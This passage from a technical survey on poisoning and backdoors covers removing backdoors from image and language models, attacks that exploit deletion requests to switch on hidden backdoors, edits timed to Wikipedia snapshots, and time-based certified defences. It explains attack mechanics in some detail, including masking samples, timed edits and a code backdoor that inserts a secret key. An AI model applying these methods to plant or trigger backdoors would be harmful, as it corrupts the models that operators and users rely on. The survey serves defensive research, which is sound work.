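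With α at only 0.05, Cognac recovered most of the accuracy lost on the two affected classes and did better than retraining without the known nodes. Four earlier methods designed for graphs mostly failed even at α = 1. In one test on a network linking computer scientists who had written papers together, Cognac raised accuracy on the affected classes from 44.3 to 79.3 per cent, compared with 90.1 per cent for a model trained on correct data. Step 2 alone raised it to 47.2 per cent and step 3 alone to 67.2 per cent.

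The side effects are less clear. In that test, accuracy on the other classes fell from 89.8 to 82.3 per cent, but in the averages Kolipaka and colleagues report over all values of α for the same network, it fell by at most 1.4 points.

Cognac probably succeeds where SSD failed because the links between nodes provide extra information. If most of a node's neighbours are biology papers, a "physics" label on that node is suspect, even if nobody has flagged it. Separate photographs have no such links. Cognac also assumes that linked nodes tend to belong to the same class, and Kolipaka and colleagues tested it mainly on networks where they do.

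### Repairing from a list with false alarms

In all of these tests, every sample on the operator's list was poisoned. Lists from traceback tools also contain clean samples, which often outnumber the poisoned ones. The Δ-Influence study by Li and colleagues tested five repair methods on such lists: retraining, fine-tuning the whole model on the remaining data, SSD, SCRUB and Bad Teacher, which trains the model to give random answers on the listed samples.

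Retraining and fine-tuning both removed the attacks and kept accuracy high, and fine-tuning took much less computation. SSD and SCRUB also removed the attacks but lowered accuracy, while Bad Teacher left the attacks working. Fine-tuning's success is unexpected because Pawelczyk and colleagues had found that it did little against Witches' Brew, even with a perfect list. Until someone explains the difference, an operator shouldn't rely on fine-tuning for clean-label attacks.

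False alarms harm some of these methods more than others because each uses the list differently. Retraining and fine-tuning only leave out the listed samples. With the Δ-Influence list for the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, this removes 6.6 per cent of the clean data, which usually does a classifier little harm. SCRUB pushes the model away from its predictions on every listed image, even though most of those predictions were correct. SSD would compute its importance scores from a set that is 87 per cent clean, and would shrink parameters that the model needs to classify ordinary photographs.

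Some detectors produced worse lists. For the same attack, Spectral Signature flagged about 34,000 of the 50,000 images. After SCRUB used the lists from Spectral Signature, Activation Clustering or EK-FAC, the models were no better than untrained ones, which was the only reason the attacks stopped working. SCRUB did not ruin the models when it used the frequency-based detector's lists, but the attack still worked in all six combinations of attack and dataset.

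Even retraining produces a less accurate model if it leaves out too much clean data because of false alarms. On Imagenette, a much smaller dataset, EK-FAC and Δ-Influence both found at least 99 per cent of the BadNet poison from one attack event, and retraining brought the attack's success rate below 1 per cent with either method. But EK-FAC also flagged about 3,000 clean images, compared with about 900 for Δ-Influence. The retrained model's accuracy was 68.7 per cent with EK-FAC and 79.7 per cent with Δ-Influence.

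### Precision or recall

Whether a trace should aim for recall or precision depends on the repair that follows. An operator who will retrain needs high recall and can accept a fair number of false alarms. For SSD or Potion, a short list with almost no false alarms is better, even if it misses most of the poison.

A tool that ranks samples can supply both kinds of list. If an operator ranks the training data by GAS, the rescaled influence score of Hammoudeh and Lowd, the top 50 samples might be almost all poisoned, and Potion could use them for a quick repair. The operator could then retrain without the top 2,000 to exclude poisoned samples ranked lower. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, but it would suit an operator who needs a stopgap during retraining.

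The share of poisoned samples that must be found for retraining to work also varies with the attack. Li and colleagues found that BadNet weakened gradually as they removed more poisoned samples, while the frequency trigger survived unless they removed nearly all of them. They recommend the frequency trigger as a harder test for future repair methods. By contrast, retraining stopped Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 at an α of only 0.19.

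That result also shows a limit of α as a measure. Goel and colleagues chose the found samples at random, but a trace starts from an attack event and tends to find the samples that contributed most to it, so retraining may work at a lower α than their results suggest. The same bias can make SSD and Potion less effective, because they assume that the found samples are typical of the rest. If the attacker used two triggers and the trace found only samples with one, these methods may not identify the parameters behind the other.

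### Repair without the training samples

An operator who knows the trigger doesn't need to find any of the poisoned samples, because they can make new ones. The subtraction method that Abdelraheem and colleagues used on the image model CLIP works this way, requiring the model and the trigger but no traceback.

In a larger test, Abdelraheem and colleagues poisoned CLIP using 500,000 image-caption pairs, then repaired it using 1,500 pairs with the trigger added. They compared this with CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes the model on 100,000 clean pairs. They also tested the harder case in which the operator does not know the trigger. The operator then uses a tool called DECREE to find a small pattern that makes the model treat all images alike, and substitutes this pattern for the real trigger. Each cell gives the attack's success rate followed by accuracy on clean images, both in per cent.

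| Repair | BadNet | Blended (faint noise) | WaNet (slight warping) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 / 61.7 | 99.7 / 61.4 | 93.1 / 61.3 |
| CleanCLIP | 4.1 / 51.4 | 0.1 / 51.0 | 0.0 / 51.1 |
| Subtraction, known trigger | 0.4 / 59.3 | 0.1 / 60.5 | 0.1 / 60.1 |
| Subtraction, reconstructed trigger | 0.3 / 60.3 | 0.9 / 55.6 | 0.6 / 56.9 |

The reconstructed pattern does not have to match the real trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues noticed that the real attack kept weakening after the reconstructed one had stopped working, so they continued subtracting for a few more steps unless accuracy fell too far. Gradient ascent was much less reliable with these imperfect patterns, and left the Blended attack working 76 per cent of the time. Using more examples with the trigger did not clearly improve the subtraction, which suggests that the operator should focus on reconstructing the trigger accurately.

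The repair also transfers between models. The change computed on a model trained on ImageNet removed the same BadNet trigger from a model trained on other photographs, even though the attacker had assigned the trigger a different label in the second model. The attack's success rate fell from 91.2 to 1.0 per cent, and accuracy fell from 74.8 to 69.3 per cent. This could help an operator who has trained several models on data from the same bad supplier.

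This repair is weakest when it has to search for the trigger. DECREE does not detect BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its patch for CLIP, so the repair cannot start unless the trigger is already known. On a larger version of CLIP, subtraction with a reconstructed trigger left the BadNet attack working 15 per cent of the time.

*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) applies the same idea when the original training data are gone. It estimates the direction to subtract from a small set of corrupted samples, and reports results for random label errors as well as backdoors. In explaining why this works, it cautions that the direction is largely but not entirely separate from what the model learned from clean data.

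### Removing backdoors from language models

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors in language models could survive the safety training meant to make them behave well. Researchers have since developed repairs that target the backdoor itself.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, edit the model's parameters directly, without further training. Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running list of numbers, the model's internal state. Kim and colleagues run the same prompts with and without the trigger and average the internal states in each case. The difference between the two averages, after a small adjustment, gives the direction $b$ in which the trigger pushes the state. The simplest repair changes each matrix $W$ that writes to the state so that it can no longer write anything along $b$:

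$$W'=W-b\,b^{\top}W .$$

This works against the backdoor, but $b$ overlaps with the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, the simple edit made harmful answers more frequent by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore uses $u$, the part of $b$ at right angles to four refusal directions:

$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

The layer still can't write along $b$, because $b^{\top}u=\lVert u\rVert^2$ and so $b^{\top}W'=0$. Its output along the refusal directions doesn't change, because $u$ has no component along them. With small corrections after each layer, harmful answers rose by 5.8 points instead of 14.

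Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on two models with 4 billion parameters. The attacks made the models insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key into code, each with two kinds of trigger. They compared it with four methods that retrain the model briefly:

- **Clean fine-tuning** uses ordinary prompts and answers.
- **OSFT** does the same but puts the trigger into the prompts, so that the model learns to ignore it.
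- **CROW** penalises large changes in the internal state from one layer to the next.
- **BD-VAX** makes backdoored copies of the model to find out which components a backdoor tends to use, suppresses these and then fine-tunes.

The table shows the average success rate of the six attacks after each repair, and the change in the share of harmful requests the model answers.

| Method | Attack success, Gemma (%) | Attack success, Qwen (%) | Harmful answers, Gemma (points) | Harmful answers, Qwen (points) |
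|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.5 | 99.1 | – | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3 | 65.4 | +1.4 | −2.4 |
| OSFT | 29.4 | 29.6 | +6.0 | +3.4 |
| CROW | 5.0 | 63.3 | +19.8 | +3.6 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6 | 27.8 | +6.5 | +1.4 |
| NEEDLE | 1.7 | 5.0 | +4.0 | −3.7 |

The averages make OSFT look worse than it is. It cut the insults and false refusals to 1 per cent or less in both models, matching or beating NEEDLE in all but one case. Nearly all of its average comes from the attacks on code, which still worked between 84 and 92 per cent of the time. OSFT's training data came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, whereas NEEDLE's direction for these attacks was estimated from coding prompts. OSFT might have done much better if its training data had also included coding prompts with the trigger. NEEDLE has a clearer advantage on false refusals, where OSFT raised the share of harmful requests that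 the models answered by 12 to 19 percentage points, compared with at most 9 for NEEDLE.

Both methods need the trigger. An operator who has observed an attack may already have it, or may be able to recover it with a scanner such as the one Bullwinkel and colleagues built.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that removing a known backdoor can also remove unknown ones. They used six language models that each contained up to eight backdoors. One trigger made the model switch to French and another to German, others changed its tone or its use of capital letters, and two made it write a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text, inserting the trigger into 1 per cent of the samples and leaving the text after it unchanged.

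In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed capital letters also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on text without triggers left all the backdoors working, so forgetting during further training doesn't explain the suppression. In models whose developers had planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, removing one also removed the other. The fixed sentences, however, kept appearing whichever other type of backdoor the researchers removed.

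To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activity of every part of the model on text with a given trigger. An unknown backdoor stopped working when this change was close to the change that removing the backdoor directly would have caused. In the Llama and Qwen models, the distance between the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.95 with the backdoor's remaining success rate, which dropped sharply once the distance fell below a certain point.

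A developer could plant harmless backdoors on purpose and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes this. The developer trains the model to respond to a made-up trigger, then trains it to give safe or helpful answers when that trigger appears. The method relies on the observation that backdoors for the same task cause very similar changes inside a model, even if their triggers differ. The developer would therefore have to guess what kind of behaviour the attacker planted.

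It is too early to rely on this against a real attacker. Bouger and colleagues tested only triggers made of three rare words, so the models may have learned to ignore odd three-word phrases in general. A trigger based on a topic or a date might survive. Bouger and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows about the method could design a backdoor whose removal requires a very different change from the usual ones.

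## When removing data makes a model less safe

Deleting suspected samples can increase the attacker's influence over a model if the list of suspects is incomplete or partly wrong. Every repair that deletes samples or retrains without them wrongly assumes that using such a list may lower accuracy but will still reduce the attacker's influence, because less of the attacker's data remains in training. In the earlier example of three poisoned stop signs and one honest one, removing the honest sign made the model certain of the attacker's answer.

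An attacker can plant both kinds of sample. Suppose $m$ poisoned samples teach a simple model to read a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit, while $c$ masking samples from the same attacker teach it to read the sign correctly. The model then gives the attacker's answer the probability

$$p=\frac{m}{m+c}.$$

With 100 poisoned and 300 masking samples, $p$ is 0.25, so the model classifies the signs correctly and passes its tests. If the operator later deletes the 300 masking samples, $p$ rises to 1.

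The attacker may only have to ask for data to be removed. European and Californian privacy laws let people have their personal data erased, and *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) cites an American case from 2021 in which the duty to erase data extended to models trained on it.

### Deletion requests that switch an attack on

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of attack. Its example is a social network whose filter sorts photographs into "safe" and "unsafe". An attacker wants one compromising picture of a politician to pass the filter just before an election. An ordinary poisoning attack takes effect as soon as the operator deploys the model, which may be months too early. Masking samples let the attacker choose when the attack starts, by sending a request to delete them.

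Di and colleagues tested the idea with clean-label attacks on single photographs, mostly using Witches' Brew. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned and masking samples each made up 0.6 per cent of the data. When the poison worked on its own, the masking samples hid it at least 70 per cent of the time in four types of neural network and about 30 per cent of the time in two others. On two sets of larger photographs, multiplying the success rates of the two steps gives 20 to 38 per cent for the whole attack, even though the attacker altered about 13 per cent of the data. These rates come from ten trials or fewer per setting. Di and colleagues point out that an attacker can rehearse on a private copy and use only a version that works. If each attempt succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89 per cent.

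In most of these tests, the operator met the request by retraining from scratch, so the attack doesn't exploit a flaw in unlearning. The more closely an unlearning method imitates retraining, the more reliably it should activate the attack.

The original attack required knowledge of the model, but papers from 2025 and 2026 relaxed this and other requirements. *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) describes a way to hide backdoors without access to the model. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes an attack that uses no special masking samples. The attacker plants a weak backdoor and strengthens it by requesting the deletion of unaltered images, so an operator who inspects the request finds nothing wrong with it. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that keeps every label correct and deletes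 only samples the attacker submitted. The table shows how often the trigger worked before and after the deletion.

| Study | Dataset | How the operator deleted | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alam and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | SISA (exact) | 17.9 | 99.3 |
| Alam and colleagues | GTSRB (traffic signs) | SISA | 6.6 | 96.5 |
| Alam and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | SISA | 9.2 | 93.8 |
| Arazzi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Five approximate methods | 28.3 | 78.2–92.7 |
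| Zhao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | SISA | 8.9 | 89.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Two approximate methods | 12.7–13.7 | 87.0–87.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | ImageNet-10 (photographs) | SISA | 10.7 | 80.3 |

Arazzi and colleagues did not test exact deletion, so their result could have been a side effect of crude unlearning methods. But when Zhao and colleagues repeated the attack with SISA, an exact deletion method, and deleted only images that the model had trained on, the attack's success rate still rose from 15.8 to 76.7 per cent.

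In Zhao and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, the deletion request covered 250 of the 50,000 images. With the approximate unlearning methods, the model's accuracy on clean images fell by 10 to 13 points, which an operator would notice. But deleting the same number of clean images caused a similar drop, so the operator could easily blame the unlearning method.

The attack also works in federated learning. In *BadFU*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) usually tested it with five clients, one of them malicious, and poisoned less than 1.7 per cent of the combined data. They report that the backdoor became active whether the server removed data by retraining or by one of three approximate methods, and that ordinary deletion requests did not activate it.

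All of these tests used image classifiers. Research on language models has found related dangers. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack that needs no poisoning, in which ordinary deletion requests damage a model's knowledge of a subject that none of the requests mention. In *Forgetting to Forget* (2025), the attacker carries out the unlearning and releases a model that appears to have unlearned some information but outputs it when given a trigger.

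### Attacks that make deletion expensive

Marchant and colleagues' attack is designed to make the operator use as much computation as possible on deletion, without adding harmful behaviour to the model. It targets an unlearning method for simple models that comes with a mathematical guarantee. For each deletion, the method makes a fast update based on the influence function, then estimates the largest error the update could have caused and adds it to a running total. When the total passes a limit, the method retrains the model from scratch and resets the total to zero. The attacker submits samples whose removal adds unusually large amounts to the total, so the model has to be retrained more often.

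In a test on telling handwritten threes from eights, the method normally handled 132 deletions between retrainings, but only about eight when the deleted samples were the attacker's. That number fell by 67 to 79 per cent on three other datasets, and in one setting every deletion triggered retraining. The model's accuracy hardly changed.

If retraining takes $R$ times as long as a fast update, and the method makes $k$ fast updates between retrainings, the average deletion takes

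$$\frac{k+R}{k+1}$$

times as long as a fast update. Marchant and colleagues cite a figure of about 1,000 for $R$. The average is then 8.5 without the attack and 110 with it, so the attack makes each deletion about 13 times as expensive.

This matters most to an operator who handles a steady stream of small requests. An operator who has traced 500 poisoned samples can delete them all at once and will have to retrain at most once. The attack can therefore make the repair stage ($t_5$ to $t_6$) take as long as full retraining, but no longer.

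Unlearning methods with a fixed running time are immune to this attack, although Marchant and colleagues warn that the same samples might then leave the deletion incomplete. They also suggest making the model less sensitive to single samples. They did not test this as a defence, but their results include some evidence for it. With the strongest settings they tried, the unlearning method handled 512 of the attacker's deletions between retrainings, but accuracy was 92 per cent instead of 95. The study covers only logistic regression, and no comparable guarantee existed for deep networks at the time.

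### When the operator's own trace chooses the samples

In all of these attacks, an outsider chooses which samples the operator deletes. After an attack event, the operator instead deletes the samples that a traceback tool identifies as pushing the model towards the attacker's answer. Masking samples push the model away from that answer, so the influence function gives them negative scores. Poison Forensics discards them as innocent because the attack gets stronger without them. Deleting the samples found by an accurate trace therefore removes the poison and leaves the masks in place.

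The simple model shows what happens when the trace is less accurate. If it removes a share $\alpha$ of the poisoned samples and a share $\mu$ of the masking samples, the odds of the attacker's answer change from $m/c$ to

$$\frac{m}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\mu}.$$

Deletion makes the attack stronger only if $\mu$ is larger than $\alpha$, meaning the trace removes a larger share of the masks than of the poison. Random deletions remove about the same share of both and leave the odds unchanged. This agrees with Di and colleagues' finding that their attack survived random deletions, and with Lu and colleagues' tests, in which ordinary deletion requests did not activate the backdoor. But if a trace removes half of the 100 poisoned samples and 90 per cent of the 300 masking samples, $p$ rises from 0.25 to 0.63.

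A trace could go wrong in this way if it selects samples by resemblance rather than by their effect on the model. Masking samples may contain the same trigger as the poisoned ones, and Di and colleagues found that the two kinds also have similar features. Ranking by a language model's internal representations had this weakness in the earlier decoy test. Searching for the trigger phrase is less risky because it finds both kinds, and removing both ends the attack.

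The danger also returns if the attacker can choose the event. An attacker could report a stickered stop sign that the model read correctly and claim that the answer "stop" was wrong. The trace would then find the masks, because they are the samples that led to that answer. A person can see from the photograph that the model was right, so someone should confirm that $y_a$ is an error before the trace begins. Confirming an error is harder when a language model has answered a disputed question.

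In a more elaborate attack, the same samples would plant one backdoor and mask a second. The attacker would use the first backdoor openly, and the operator would correctly trace it to those samples and delete them, which would activate the second. Accurate tracing wouldn't prevent this, because the samples really did cause the behavior the operator traced. None of the studies described here tested such an attack. It would be harder to build than ordinary masking, because the attacker would have to predict which samples the operator's tool will flag and make sure that deleting them leaves enough of the second attack's poison behind.

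### Safeguards for deletion

Deleting data produces a new model, which needs the same tests that most operators run before release. Alam and colleagues found that three backdoor scanners (STRIP, Neural Cleanse and Beatrix) missed fully masked backdoors, so testing only before release is not enough. All three did flag a CIFAR-10 model in which weaker masking left a simple backdoor working 63 per cent of the time, so they would probably also flag a fully masked backdoor once its masks are removed. This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't extend to Di and colleagues' attack, which has no trigger to find.

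The operator can also compare the new model with the old one. Deleting a few hundred samples should change few answers, so staff can run both models on recent inputs and review the ones where they disagree. This would miss a trigger that nobody has used yet, but continuing the comparison after release would catch its first uses.

A backdoor can be hard to remove even after it has been found. Zhao and colleagues tried fine-pruning, which removes the parts of a network that clean images activate least. After deletion, the attack kept working until pruning had seriously damaged the model's accuracy. Arazzi and colleagues tested I-BAU, a defence that makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. It weakened the attack, but the attack still worked 57 to 71 per cent of the time.

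In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens if an operator accepts whatever images a user submits for deletion. When the operator used gradient ascent to unlearn slightly altered copies of training images, a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to as little as 3.6 per cent. They then tried six ways of recognising such copies, including image hashes and pixel-by-pixel comparison. None worked well, because the altered images were often closer to the originals than an honest user's re-saved copy would be.

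A better procedure uses the request only to find the matching image in the archive, then deletes the archived copy. This keeps altered images out, but the attacker can still choose which genuine ones to delete. When Huang and colleagues tried 3,000 random sets of ten training images, the worst set raised the error on the remaining data to 30.9 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for a normal set.

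Checking that users delete only their own data would have stopped some of the earlier attacks, but not the one by Zhao and colleagues, which was designed to pass that check. For language models, *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes that users name only the person or subject to forget and that the operator decide what to unlearn, so an attacker could no longer hand-pick the samples.

*FedMUA* (2025) tests a defence for federated learning that treats deletion requests as malicious if their updates are larger than the upper quartile, and shrinks those updates to a half or a tenth of their size. About a quarter of updates will exceed that threshold even if every request is honest, so some people's data would remain partly in the model.

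**Deleting by source.** If one account supplied both the poison and the masks, deleting everything from that account removes the whole attack. The earlier tests of tracing by contributor support this approach for ordinary poisoning, but they did not include masked attacks. An attacker can get around it by using separate accounts for the poison and the masks. It also deletes too much when an honest user wants only one photograph removed. The operator could instead treat a deletion request as a reason to examine the account's other samples and to look for other accounts that submitted similar samples at the same time.

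Retraining protects against Huang and colleagues' altered copies because the operator leaves out the archived originals and never trains on what the user sent. It is no defence against masked poisoning unless the operator also finds the poison that remains, because retraining is how Di and colleagues activated the attack. Once someone notices the active attack, finding the poison is an ordinary tracing problem, and the log of recent deletions is a good place to look for the account responsible.

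An attacker may also try to delete the evidence of an attack. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that the attacker can remove after using it, by requesting the deletion of some of the poisoned samples. The model then behaves normally, and some of the samples needed to trace the attack are gone. An operator who keeps the earlier model and a compact record of training, such as the one UTrace saves, may still be able to trace the attack to a contributor.

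Some unexpected behaviour after a deletion may be harmless. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) reports that researchers have proposed planting a response that stays hidden during normal use and appears only once the deletion has taken effect, to prove that a company deleted someone's data.

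## Limiting attacks by time instead of by number of samples

Some defences mathematically guarantee that an attack below a certain size cannot change the model's answer. Size usually means the number of poisoned samples. Wang and Feizi argue that this is a poor measure wherever an attacker can easily post more samples, and they propose measuring how long the attack takes instead.

### Why a limit on the number of samples is weak

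Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, lets models trained on separate parts of the data vote, as SISA does. Each sample affects only one model, so an attacker has to poison many parts to change the result. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, give the exact condition. If the winning answer has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up has $V_2$, an attacker who changes $r$ samples cannot alter the answer as long as

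$$V_1-V_2\ge 2r+1.$$

The factor of 2 is needed because a poisoned model can switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up. The condition assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned sample controls a model's vote.

Souly and colleagues poisoned models with 250 documents. To withstand that many, the winner needs a lead of 501 votes, so the operator has to train at least 501 models even if they always agree. An attacker who knows this can post 251 documents. Each further document takes the attacker almost no effort but requires the operator to train two more models.

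According to Wang and Feizi, existing defences often work only if no more than about 0.1 per cent of the training data is poisoned. On the open web, nobody knows how much an attacker will post, and one person can pose as many users. But no matter how much an attacker publishes today, none of it can appear in data collected a year ago.

### Earliness and duration

Wang and Feizi give each training sample a birth date $t$, the time at which it became available for collection. They count time in whole periods, such as months. Let $P$ be the set of all samples that the attacker inserted or removed, and $t_{\text{end}}$ the last period of data collection. The two measures are

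$$\text{earliness}=t_{\text{end}}-\min_{P}t+1,\qquad \text{duration}=\max_{P}t-\min_{P}t+1.$$

Suppose data collection ends in December 2025, and the attacker's first poisoned photograph dates from March 2025 and the last from June. The earliness is $12-3+1=10$ months and the duration is $6-3+1=4$ months. Both measures are the same whether the attacker posted five photographs in that time or five million. If the attacker were still posting in December, the duration would also be 10 months.

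A guarantee up to a certain earliness covers every attack that began within that time, so an attacker has to start earlier to have any chance of succeeding. A guarantee up to a certain duration also covers attacks that began long ago, as long as they were short.

### Whether attackers can backdate samples

Both guarantees assume that attackers cannot directly set a sample's birth date, so every sample they insert or remove is dated within the time they were active. This rules out only backdating. Attackers can still choose when to post, and they can make a genuine sample look newer by blocking its first upload and posting it later themselves.

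Whether a time limit holds depends on which date the operator uses. Many blogging programs let authors enter any publication date, and anyone can edit the date stored inside a photograph. It is safer to use the date when the operator, or an archive the operator trusts, first saved that exact content, because this may be later than the date the content was created but never earlier. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages by the date a crawler saved them, and note that this often differs from the date of writing. That error is harmless for limiting attacks, because treating an old page as new doesn't help an attacker backdate content.

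If the operator compares content, an attacker can't make a poisoned photograph look old by altering one from 2020 and uploading it again in 2025. The operator has never saved those exact pixels before, so it dates them to 2025. Copies made by other people are more of a problem. If a poisoned picture becomes popular and strangers repost it for a year, new copies appear in every month's data. This counts as a year-long attack, so the guarantee still holds, even though the attacker worked for only one day. The operator can give exact copies the date of the first one, but resized copies will look new.

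Content that changes behind an old link breaks the assumption. Many image datasets, such as LAION-5B, are lists of links, so each user downloads the pictures separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that some of the web addresses in such lists had expired and were for sale. For 60 dollars a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two large datasets. An operator who downloaded the images afterwards would get the attacker's pictures but might date them to the year of the original list. In a simulated attack on a private copy, replacing 1,000 of about 400 million images made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of real attacks of this kind in two datasets and found none.

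Hashes of the original pictures would expose every swap, but they would also reject harmless changes such as resizing. Of the images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those still matched the originals. The operator could instead date every picture to the day of the download. This would prevent backdating, but every picture would then have the same date, so a time limit would be useless. An operator who wants to limit attacks by time therefore needs copies saved at the time.

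The operator also has to date edited pages by their last edit or date each passage separately. Wikipedia reliably records the exact time of every edit, but if the operator dates an article by its creation, a paragraph that someone added yesterday may count as fifteen years old.

A stolen account from 2015 helps an attacker pass off new content as old if the operator judges content by the account's age, or if the attacker can edit old posts without changing their dates. Otherwise it doesn't help, because new posts get today's date. The operator can prevent both tricks by dating content by its first saved copy. This doesn't protect against someone who breaks into the operator's own records, so the operator should keep the dates in a log whose old entries nobody can change.

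Deletion requests are harder to deal with. An attacker who becomes active today can ask the operator to delete a genuine photograph they posted three years ago. The attack then removes a sample older than the attack itself, which the assumption rules out. If the operator retrains a three-year-old model without the photograph, the attacker has influenced that model, so the operator should treat the retrained model as new when working out any guarantee.

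### Edits timed to Wikipedia snapshots

Carlini and colleagues also studied an attack that needs only minutes. Developers who train on Wikipedia usually download an official snapshot instead of the live site. Wikipedia makes an English snapshot on the 1st and the 20th of each month, working through the articles in a fixed order. An attacker can use the previous snapshot to predict when the next one will reach an article, usually to within about half an hour, and insert a false passage just before. Even if an editor removes the passage soon afterwards, it stays in the snapshot.

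The researchers analysed 18 months of past edits and made none themselves. About 32 per cent of the removals took more than an hour. The researchers conservatively estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of the English articles, and between 0.95 and 25.3 per cent of those in 35 other languages, although blocks on the attacker's accounts would probably keep the real figures lower.

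On a monthly timeline, this attack lasts one month, the shortest possible duration, so a limit on time suits it well. Carlini and colleagues propose a defence that works as a small version of such a limit. Wikipedia would hold back each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent.

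### Temporal aggregation

Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, also lets models vote, but each model learns from a different period. Every month the operator trains one new model on the data from the latest $n$ months and keeps the older models. The latest $k$ models vote on each answer. If $f_j$ is the model from month $j$ and $i$ is the current month, the answer to the input $x$ is

$$\arg\max_{y}\sum_{j=i-k+1}^{i}\mathbb{1}[f_j(x)=y],$$

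where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In a tie, the label that comes first in a fixed list wins.

The guarantee for earliness follows from a simple count. An attack that began at most $\tau$ months ago can have affected only the last $\tau$ models. In the worst case they all vote for the same wrong answer $y'$. The right answer $y$ still wins if it has a large enough lead among the older models:

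$$\sum_{j=i-k+1}^{i-\tau}\mathbb{1}[f_j(x)=y]\;\ge\;\sum_{j=i-k+1}^{i-\tau}\mathbb{1}[f_j(x)=y']+\min(\tau,k)+b.$$

Here $b$ is 1 if $y'$ would win a tie and 0 if $y$ would. The condition must hold for every possible wrong answer.

For duration, the attack may lie anywhere in the past. Each month's data goes into $n$ successive models, so an attack that lasted $\tau$ months can affect up to $\tau+n-1$ models in a row. Let $W_s$ be such a row, starting with model $s$. The right answer is safe if, for every possible $s$ and every wrong answer,

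$$\sum_{j\notin W_s}\mathbb{1}[f_j(x)=y]\;\ge\;\sum_{j\notin W_s}\mathbb{1}[f_j(x)=y']+\min(\tau+n-1,\,k)+b,$$

where both sums run over the voting models outside the row.

If 24 models, each trained on a different month of data, all give the right answer, an attacker who poisons the last 12 months can tie the vote at 12–12. A tie is enough if the attacker's answer wins ties. Otherwise, the attacker needs a 13th month. The poisoning must therefore start at least 12 or 13 months back, and its required duration is the same. Even an attacker who controls every sample posted during 11 months can't change the answer.

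The same vote guarantees much less when the attack is measured in samples. In the worst case, one poisoned sample in each of 12 months would be enough to change the outcome, so the guarantee covers only 11 samples.

When all the models agree, the protection lasts about half as long as the period they cover, so an operator who wants to withstand two years of poisoning needs about four years of monthly models.

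### When some of the models are wrong

Suppose that 18 of the 24 models give the right answer, the other six all give the same wrong one, and the right answer wins ties. Switching six of the right votes to the wrong answer would only produce a tie, so the attacker has to switch seven, which makes it 13 to 11 for the wrong answer.

If the six wrong votes come from the oldest models, the seven newest models are all correct. An attack that began seven months ago can change their votes, so the required earliness is seven months.

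If the wrong votes come from the six newest models, the seven most recent right votes come from the seventh to the 13th model, counting back from the present. The attack must then have begun 13 months ago, just as if all 24 models had been right. Errors by the newest models don't weaken this guarantee, because it already assumes that an attacker controls those models.

The required duration is seven months in both cases because the attacker can stop after changing seven consecutive correct votes. When a topic changes, the oldest models are most likely to be wrong, which is the worse case for earliness.

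### Training each model on more months

A model trained on a single month may have too little data. Training each model on three months puts every month's data into three models, so a short attack affects more votes. The table shows how long an attack on 24 unanimous models must last to succeed. The lower figure applies when the attacker's answer wins ties.

| Months of data per model | Required duration (months) | Required earliness (months) |
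|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12–13 | 12–13 |
| 3 | 10–11 | 12–13 |
| 6 | 7–8 | 12–13 |
| 12 | 1–2 | 12–13 |

If each model is trained on 12 months of data, the attacker may need to poison only one month. But that month's data has to enter 12 successive models, which takes 12 monthly updates. The attacker therefore has to start just as early.

### What the votes show about a past attack

Wang and Feizi point out that both guarantees also apply in reverse. If an attack of a certain length could turn the clean data into the operator's data, a change of the same length would turn it back. The operator can therefore use the votes on a suspect answer to calculate a minimum age for any attack that caused it.

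Suppose that in December 2025 all 24 models, each trained on one month, read a stop sign as a speed limit. Clean data would have changed the answer only if at least 12 of the models had voted differently, or 13 if "speed limit" wins ties. Any attack that caused the error must therefore have begun by January 2025, or by December 2024 if 13 votes were needed. The operator learns this latest possible date for $t_1$ before tracing any samples, and knows that data from the summer of 2025 can't explain the error alone. The operator can't tell from the votes how far back the data is clean, or whether there was an attack at all, since a badly lit photograph could mislead all 24 models.

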